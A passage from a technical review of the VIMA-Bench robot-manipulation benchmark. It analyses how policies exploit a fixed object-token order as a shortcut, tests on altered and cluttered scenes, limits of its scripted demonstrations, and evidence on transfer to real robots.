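| Patches, cross-attention | 63.9 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 20.4 |
| Patches, concatenation | 67.1 | 62.8 | 52.0 | 19.8 |

Without the order cue, object tokens no longer outperform image patches at L2, L3 and L4. At L1, only the concatenation version still does slightly better. This weakens the same paper's comparison of the four designs, where object tokens looked clearly better.

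The cue also affects how the levels compare. VIMA's design scores almost the same on L1 and L2 with the cue, but without it the score drops by 17.6 points from L1 to L2. On task 1 without retries, the version trained on shuffled tokens passes 69.0% of episodes at L1, 18.5% at L2 and 32.5% at L3. The L2 result is close to the one in six expected from picking two of three objects at random. This policy seems to have memorised which shapes go with which textures, and it does worse on new pairings of familiar shapes and textures than on entirely new objects.

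On L4, the success rate drops from 93.0% to 23.5% on task 8 and from 98.5% to 34.0% on task 14, the two held-out tasks that VIMA's design normally passes.

These scores probably understate what the design could learn with better training. The shuffled version also drops to 16.0% on task 3 at L1, although the prompt gives both the object and the angle. The concatenation version rises from 13.0% to 78.0% on task 9, where every version of VIMA failed. Swings this large in single training runs suggest that shuffling changed more than the one cue. Repeated runs and a longer training schedule would show how much of the loss is permanent.

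### Which published scores does this affect?

The original VIMA scores are the least likely to depend on the order cue, at least if the policy received its objects from a detector, as Jiang and colleagues describe. A detector might tend to list large containers first, but its order can't reflect which block the prompt specifies. If VIMA had learned to rely on the simulator's order, switching to a detector with a different order should have lowered its scores sharply, but they fell very little.

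It is unclear why the 200M VIMA passed every L2 episode of task 1 with a detector, while the shuffled version of the same design passed 31.5% with retries. Either the original network learned to match objects to pictures and Parekh and colleagues' shuffled training was too weak to show it, or some trace of the simulator's order survived in the original system. Shuffling the tokens of the released VIMA would be a simple way to find out, but Parekh and colleagues report this test only for the policies they trained.

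MIDAS and the copy of VIMA retrained alongside it could more easily have relied on object order, because both used the simulator's exact outlines. If those outlines arrived in the same order, near-perfect scores on tasks 1, 2, 6 and 7 are weak evidence that the policies matched objects by appearance. There is some evidence that MIDAS uses appearance. Its smallest version does worse on tasks 2 and 7 when the combinations are new, which wouldn't happen if it relied only on order. Its large gain on task 9 also can't come from order alone, because the angle appears only in the prompt's pictures.

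LLaRA and the image-patch policies work from the camera image, and most of the planners find the objects themselves, so these systems don't get the cue from a list of object tokens. Comparing them fairly with MIDAS would require MIDAS's scores with shuffled tokens.

### Harder scenes

Besides the cluttered scenes, Parekh and colleagues made a version that alters the tasks themselves. Ordinary objects take the place of containers, task 3 asks for new angles, and task 11 has five blocks instead of three. A last version combines the clutter with the alterations. These are the L1 scores with intact prompts and no retries:

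| Policy | Usual | Cluttered | Altered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, cross-attention | 70.3 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 30.2 |
| Objects, concatenation | 72.2 | 60.2 | 22.5 | 14.6 |
| Patches, cross-attention | 58.2 | 27.9 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| Patches, concatenation | 61.2 | 29.2 | 16.2 | 5.7 |

Clutter hurts the patch policies most, plausibly because one patch can hold several objects. On task 1, they drop from about 90% to 22.5% and 35.5%, while the object-token policy with concatenation drops only from 99.5% to 98.5%. The order cue is a simpler explanation for this small drop than resistance to distractors, because additional distractors go at the end of the list and the target remains second.

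When the containers are replaced, VIMA's design still scores 97.5% on task 1, while the other object-token design, the concatenation policy, falls to 25.0%. The concatenation policy apparently learned to rely on the familiar container shapes. The container's place on the list could again be helping VIMA's design, but it doesn't fully explain the 97.5%, because removing the prompt from the altered scenes lowers the score to 61.0%.

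The test angles in task 3 run from 20 to 160 degrees in steps of 20. Only two of the eight, 60 and 120, appear in the training data, but VIMA's design passes 74.5% of these episodes, so it must handle some unfamiliar angles. Every test angle is within 10 degrees of a training angle, so a policy that used the nearest training angle could pass if the success condition tolerates an error of that size.

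The averages probably exaggerate how much harder the scenes are. On task 4, VIMA's design falls from 83.5% to 0.5% in the cluttered version, which has three distractors instead of two. But it scores 96.0% when a distractor always blocks a target position, which should be harder. In the altered version, all four designs score zero on task 16. Scores on task 17 are zero even in the usual scenes when retries are off, although both object-token policies pass more than 70% of its episodes with retries. These uniform zeros look more like a problem with the test settings, such as too tight a limit on actions, than a weakness shared by four different policies.

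### Similar tests on newer benchmarks

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies similar tests to LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0, two other simulated benchmarks for robot manipulation. It replaces either the nouns in an instruction or the whole instruction, using a random sentence built from verbs such as "observe" and "ignore" and adjectives such as "rusty" in the second case. A policy counts as successful if it completes the original task, so success with a random sentence suggests that the policy isn't following the instruction.

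The method improves on the VIMA-Bench tests by using the same starting scene for every version of the instruction. Parekh and colleagues couldn't do this because inconsistencies in VIMA-Bench gave each run a different set of 200 episodes. With matched scenes, a researcher can see which episodes change from success to failure when only the words change.

Other work tries to stop policies from learning shortcuts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes varying whatever shouldn't matter, for instance by generating new camera views, as a common remedy. Shuffling the object tokens during training is a similar remedy. The paper's own method, DILL, instead changes what the network learns to predict. When the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise changes on LIBERO-Plus, DILL has the highest average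 success rate among policies with the same inputs, and its scores drop much less than theirs. VIMA-Bench would need new test scenes to measure this robustness.

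## What scripted demonstrations and a simulated table leave untested

The fixed object order let policies pick up some of the information available to the scripted oracle. That information also shapes VIMA-Data in ways that shuffling the object order can't undo, and the simulator's predefined movements leave much of what makes real robots fail untested.

### What the oracle never demonstrates

The oracle gets the answer from the simulator, so it never has to search an image, compare two similar blocks or choose between two interpretations of a sentence. Its demonstrations show only what a robot should do once it knows exactly what the person wants.

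People often give unclear instructions. Someone might say "put the block in the bowl" when there are two blocks on the table, and a sensible robot would ask which one. VIMA-Bench has no action for asking a question, waiting or refusing, so the policy must try to move something at every step. Parekh and colleagues found that their policies kept acting even with no instruction at all, and they raise this as a safety concern. The training data may well encourage this behavior, since no demonstration includes a step where the right choice is to do nothing.

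The policy also doesn't have to recognise when it has finished, because in Parekh and colleagues' tests the simulator ends the episode as soon as the success condition holds. A robot in a kitchen would have to judge this for itself. That is difficult for robot systems, and stopping too early was one of the main remaining errors of the MotorMind planner.

Parekh and colleagues infer that the extra moves in some demonstrations may have taught policies to recover from mistakes. But the oracle always has the identity of the correct object, so it can only correct errors such as a block landing in the wrong spot. The demonstrations therefore contain no example of how to recover after picking up the wrong block.

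VIMA-Data keeps only successful runs, which could also skew the dataset. If the oracle fails more often in some layouts, those layouts are rarer in training than in testing. This probably has little effect on suction tasks, where the oracle should rarely fail, but it could matter for sweeping, where the result of a push is harder to predict.

Human demonstrations would vary in ways that the oracle's don't. People would clear a table in different orders, hold the same object at different points, and overshoot and correct themselves on the way. VIMA-Data can't include those overshoots and corrections, because each recorded action is just a start pose and an end pose.

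### Would human demonstrations change the results?

There seems to be no published comparison of VIMA-Data with human demonstrations of the same tasks, so it's unclear how much the policies' scores depend on how regular the oracle's demonstrations are. The experiment would take fairly little work, since a person could click on a pick point and a place point in the camera image and let the existing primitive carry out the motion. LLaRA gets 64.6% on L1 from 8,000 demonstrations, so a few thousand human ones would be enough for a comparison with the same number from the oracle.

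Human demonstrations on a real robot take much more work to collect. Stone, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models*, trained a robot policy called MOO on 59,051 episodes that people recorded by steering the arm remotely. Demonstrators' time was limited, so when the team added 90 new objects, it recorded only picking, the quickest skill. Scripted demonstrations avoid this kind of compromise.

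MOO's results also suggest that VIMA-Bench should vary the number of different objects in training. When trained on 106 objects, MOO picked up familiar objects 98% of the time and unfamiliar ones 79% of the time. When trained on only 16, it picked up familiar objects 88% of the time and unfamiliar ones 19% of the time. VIMA-Bench's standard training set has a fixed collection of objects, so the L3 scores don't show how many objects a policy needs to train on before it can handle new ones.

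### What the ready-made movements hide

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's realism, the complexity of the tasks and the choice of primitives are limited. They defend these limits by saying they built the benchmark to study multi-task ability, generalization and the understanding of multimodal prompts. They add that pick-and-place and wiping cover a wide range of tabletop work, including jobs for warehouse robots, and suggest that later projects combine multimodal prompts with more realistic simulators.

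That's a good defence of the benchmark as a test of prompts, because it's easier to tell whether a policy knows which block to move if the arm never drops the block. The defence is weaker for real robots. Jiang and colleagues write that VIMA would need "only minimal modifications" to control a robot at a lower level, such as by setting the torque at each joint. Changing the output layer might be simple, but the policy would then have to learn everything the primitive currently does.

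VIMA-Bench tests little of the control a robot needs to pick up an object once it has located it. To pick up a red block, the policy gives a position and a rotation, and the suction cup lifts the block. Stone and colleagues' robot has a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. Its policy repeatedly outputs a small change in the hand's position and orientation, along with how far the gripper should open, until the block is in the air. It has to get the height, the angle of approach and the moment of closing right. Stone and colleagues expect that their robot may struggle to grasp objects with very different shapes or sizes from those in training, even when it has located them correctly.

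The primitive also prevents corrections in the middle of a movement. MOO marks the target object with a single dot on the camera image, and Stone and colleagues tested it with misplaced dots. The robot succeeded in five of five trials with a correct dot and in three of five with a dot more than 5 centimetres from the object, though five trials per condition is far too few to estimate a success rate. In some trials, the robot reached for the wrong spot first, then changed course and found the object. A policy in VIMA-Bench couldn't change course this way, because the arm completes the whole movement before the policy acts again.

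A policy's speed doesn't affect its VIMA-Bench score, because the simulator waits for each move. Stone and colleagues couldn't make MOO larger than 111 million parameters without slowing the robot too much. LLaRA has about 7 billion parameters, but VIMA-Bench doesn't penalize it for taking longer to choose a move.

The size of the network also seems to matter much more on a real robot:

| Policy | Parameters | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects |
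|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA, simulated (L1 and L3) | 200M | 81.5 | 78.7 |
| VIMA, simulated (L1 and L3) | 2M | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| MOO, real robot, picking only | 111M | 98 | 79 |
| MOO, real robot, picking only | 10.2M | 54 | 50 |
| MOO, real robot, picking only | 2.4M | 39 | 13 |

The two policies differ in design, data and tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it fits the idea that the primitives remove much of the difficulty, which would explain why even a tiny VIMA does well.

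The images are simpler too. Jiang and colleagues used ray tracing, a technique for realistic lighting, to make their demonstration images look better, but the policies train and run on plainer images from PyBullet's default renderer.

### VIMA's design on a real robot

Stone and colleagues built a "VIMA-like" baseline to compare with MOO. It keeps VIMA's cross-attention but drops its object tokens and two-pose output, because their robot moves freely in space and opens and closes its gripper continuously. The prompt token is an image that marks the target, and the current camera image replaces the object tokens. The baseline learned from human demonstrations on the real robot, so its results provide little evidence about VIMA-Data or how well the original VIMA would transfer.

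Jiang and colleagues nevertheless cite this baseline as showing "strong performance on real robots", which is true only for familiar objects. Stone and colleagues report that their baselines are competitive on combinations of objects and skills from training but "fail to generalize to novel objects". MOO did substantially better on new objects and was more robust to new backgrounds and rooms. The study includes 1,472 real-robot trials, but its robustness tests are small, with 6 trials on additional household objects, 14 on patterned tablecloths and 14 in new kitchens and offices.

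### From VIMA-Data to a real arm

LLaRA provides the most direct evidence on transfer to a real robot. Li and colleagues trained it on VIMA-Data, then ran it on a real arm with a gripper and an overhead camera, using VIMA-Bench's action format. The three tasks were to move a toy into a bowl, rotate a toy by a given angle and move a toy onto a tray, with 20 episodes each. All ten plastic toys were new to the policy, and the instructions named them in words, so the trials didn't test prompts with pictures.

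The policies in the table below trained on 8,000 simulated demonstrations and got no real-world training.

| Version | Simulated L1 | Simulated L2 | Simulated L3 | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRA | 57.3 | 46.2 | 42.9 | 36.7 |
| LLaRA with the extra training exercises | 59.2 | 58.8 | 52.1 | 16.7 |
| Actions as special codes | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

LLaRA succeeded in 22 of 60 real-world episodes, a decent result for a policy whose only robot training was in a simulator. But GPT-4o, with no training on VIMA-Data, succeeded in 19 of 60, and the difference is well within what chance could produce.

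The extra exercises raised LLaRA's scores on all three simulated levels but cut its successes on the real arm from 22 to 10. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the exercises made the model focus too much on the simulated scenes. If so, a team choosing between the two versions by VIMA-Bench score would have picked the one that did worse on the real arm.

The version with special codes failed every real episode, even after training on all 660,000 demonstrations. A similar version trained on the same demonstrations had reached 86.2% on L1 in simulation. Li and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the large amount of data a model needs to learn the codes. That explains the result at 8,000 demonstrations better than the one at 660,000.

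The coordinates are a more likely cause. LLaRA outputs points in the camera image, and a calibration step converts them to positions on the real table. The special codes stand for positions in the robot's coordinates, so a model that uses them has to learn how the simulated camera's view maps onto the simulated table. That mapping is wrong for a different camera in a different place. Li and colleagues also trained the version with special codes further on real images, but they used an object-detection dataset, which wouldn't have taught it the new mapping.

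VIMA has the same problem because it also outputs positions on the simulated table. Jiang and colleagues write that a better object detector would let VIMA work in the real world with few changes. A better detector would help it find objects, but someone would still have to match the camera's position to the simulator's, convert the coordinates, or retrain the policy.

### A little real data, and new wording

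Li and colleagues trained LLaRA further on two small real-world datasets, one for detecting objects and one for actions. The best version, which used the extra exercises and a separate object detector, succeeded in 55 of 60 episodes after training on the action dataset, up from 16 without real data. The exercises therefore seem to hurt when the model has trained only on simulated data but help once it trains on real images.

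Real data doesn't always help. The plain version of LLaRA fell from 22 successes to 16 after training on the action dataset, and to zero after training on the detection dataset.

Li and colleagues also tested the best version on variations of the bowl task and on a new task, weighing an object on a scale and putting it back:

| Test | Simulated data only | With real action data |
|---|---|---|
| Move a toy into the bowl | 35 | 90 |
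| The same, with a distractor | 10 | 75 |
| The same, with complex rewording | 0 | 40 |
| Weigh an object and put it back | 0 | 20 |

Rewording the instruction more than halved the success rate, even after the extra training. GPT-4 wrote the ten new wordings, so they aren't quite what people would say, but they vary more than VIMA-Bench's templates. In simulation, paraphrasing had lowered the success rate of VIMA's design by 0.7 to 2.5 points, depending on the level. The two results come from different policies and paraphrases, so they don't contradict each other, but a small loss in VIMA-Bench is weak evidence that a robot will understand people's own phrasing.

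### A planner on eight real tasks

Taji and colleagues ran their planner, MALLVi, 20 times on each of eight real-world tasks of their own. It averaged 86.9%, compared with 70.6% for ReKep, the strongest rival they rebuilt. MALLVi scored 100% on placing food, 95% on placing shapes, 90% on stacking blocks and on a shopping list, 85% on stacking cups, 80% on putting objects in a mug and on arithmetic problems, and 75% on rearranging objects.

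That is close to MALLVi's scores in VIMA-Bench, but the tasks are different and the planner never trained on VIMA-Data, so the similarity is weak evidence about transfer. Removing the Reflector, the agent that checks each move and triggers another attempt, is a more informative test. MALLVi scored 100% on VIMA-Bench's simple manipulation tasks with or without it. On the real robot, removing it lowered the score from 100% to 85% for placing food and from 95% to 60% for placing shapes. Across all eight tasks, successes fell from 139 of 160 to 98.

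MALLVi had almost no errors to recover from in the simple simulated tasks, but many in the real ones. The published scores don't show whether these errors came from the camera, the grasp or the plan. Taji and colleagues name MALLVi's fixed set of basic actions as a limitation because it makes the system less able to adapt to unexpected contact or positions the arm can't reach.

### Do the scores predict real success?

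No published study seems to have measured how well VIMA-Bench scores predict success on a real robot. The LLaRA trials come closest, but only three versions have corresponding simulated and real scores. Of the two that worked at all, the one with the higher simulated score did worse on the real robot.

A proper test would run perhaps ten policies with a wide range of VIMA-Bench scores on a real table with similar objects, then calculate the correlation between their simulated and real scores. It would need many more than 20 episodes per task. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error with 20 episodes is about plus or minus 22 points, larger than most differences between good policies. The real set-up could use the same pick-and-place format and a suction cup, so that any drop in success would come mostly from perception and contact rather than from a different kind of control.

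Until someone does this, a large gap in VIMA-Bench scores is probably still some evidence of which policy follows prompts better, but a gap of a few points shouldn't influence the choice of a policy for a real robot.

### The benchmark's place in 2026

Newer tests vary much of what VIMA-Bench holds fixed. LIBERO-PRO checks whether policies have merely memorised the tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, and LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, the robot, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent robot policies on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions. The six averaged between 96.5% and 98.1% on standard LIBERO, but their averages spread over 14.6 points on LIBERO-Plus and 31.1 points on LIBERO-Para. One policy, GR00T-N1.7, scored 97.9% on the standard tasks and 94.9%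 with altered lighting, but 64.4% with altered cameras and 38.4% with changes to the robot. These results also come from simulation, but they give good reason to suspect that policies with similar L1 scores in VIMA-Bench would also score further apart if someone moved the camera or reworded the prompts.

At least one major evaluation toolkit, *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), leaves out VIMA-Bench. It can run the same robot policy on 14 benchmarks, including LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO, VLABench and RoboTwin 2.0. Three others, MIKASA-Robo, LIBERO-Mem and RoboMME, test memory, which VIMA-Bench covers with tasks such as 5 and 16. One reason for the omission may be that VIMA-Bench takes actions as pairs of poses, while many current policies steer the arm in small continuous steps that would need converting.

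A shared toolkit would be useful for VIMA-Bench, given how much trouble Parekh and colleagues had with the released copy of VIMA. Choi and colleagues found that one undocumented setting could ruin a working policy. Giving the policy X-VLA the wrong measurement of the robot's state cut its LIBERO score from 97.8% to 42%. A similar mismatch could easily account for the 15 points the released VIMA lost on L1.

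Researchers still use VIMA-Bench. MALLVi, CAICL and IVRA, all from 2026, report scores on it, but the first two are planners and IVRA modifies an already trained LLaRA. Choi and colleagues found that 81% of the more than 509 models on their leaderboard had results on only one benchmark, so few policies in current use have scores that can be compared with VIMA's.
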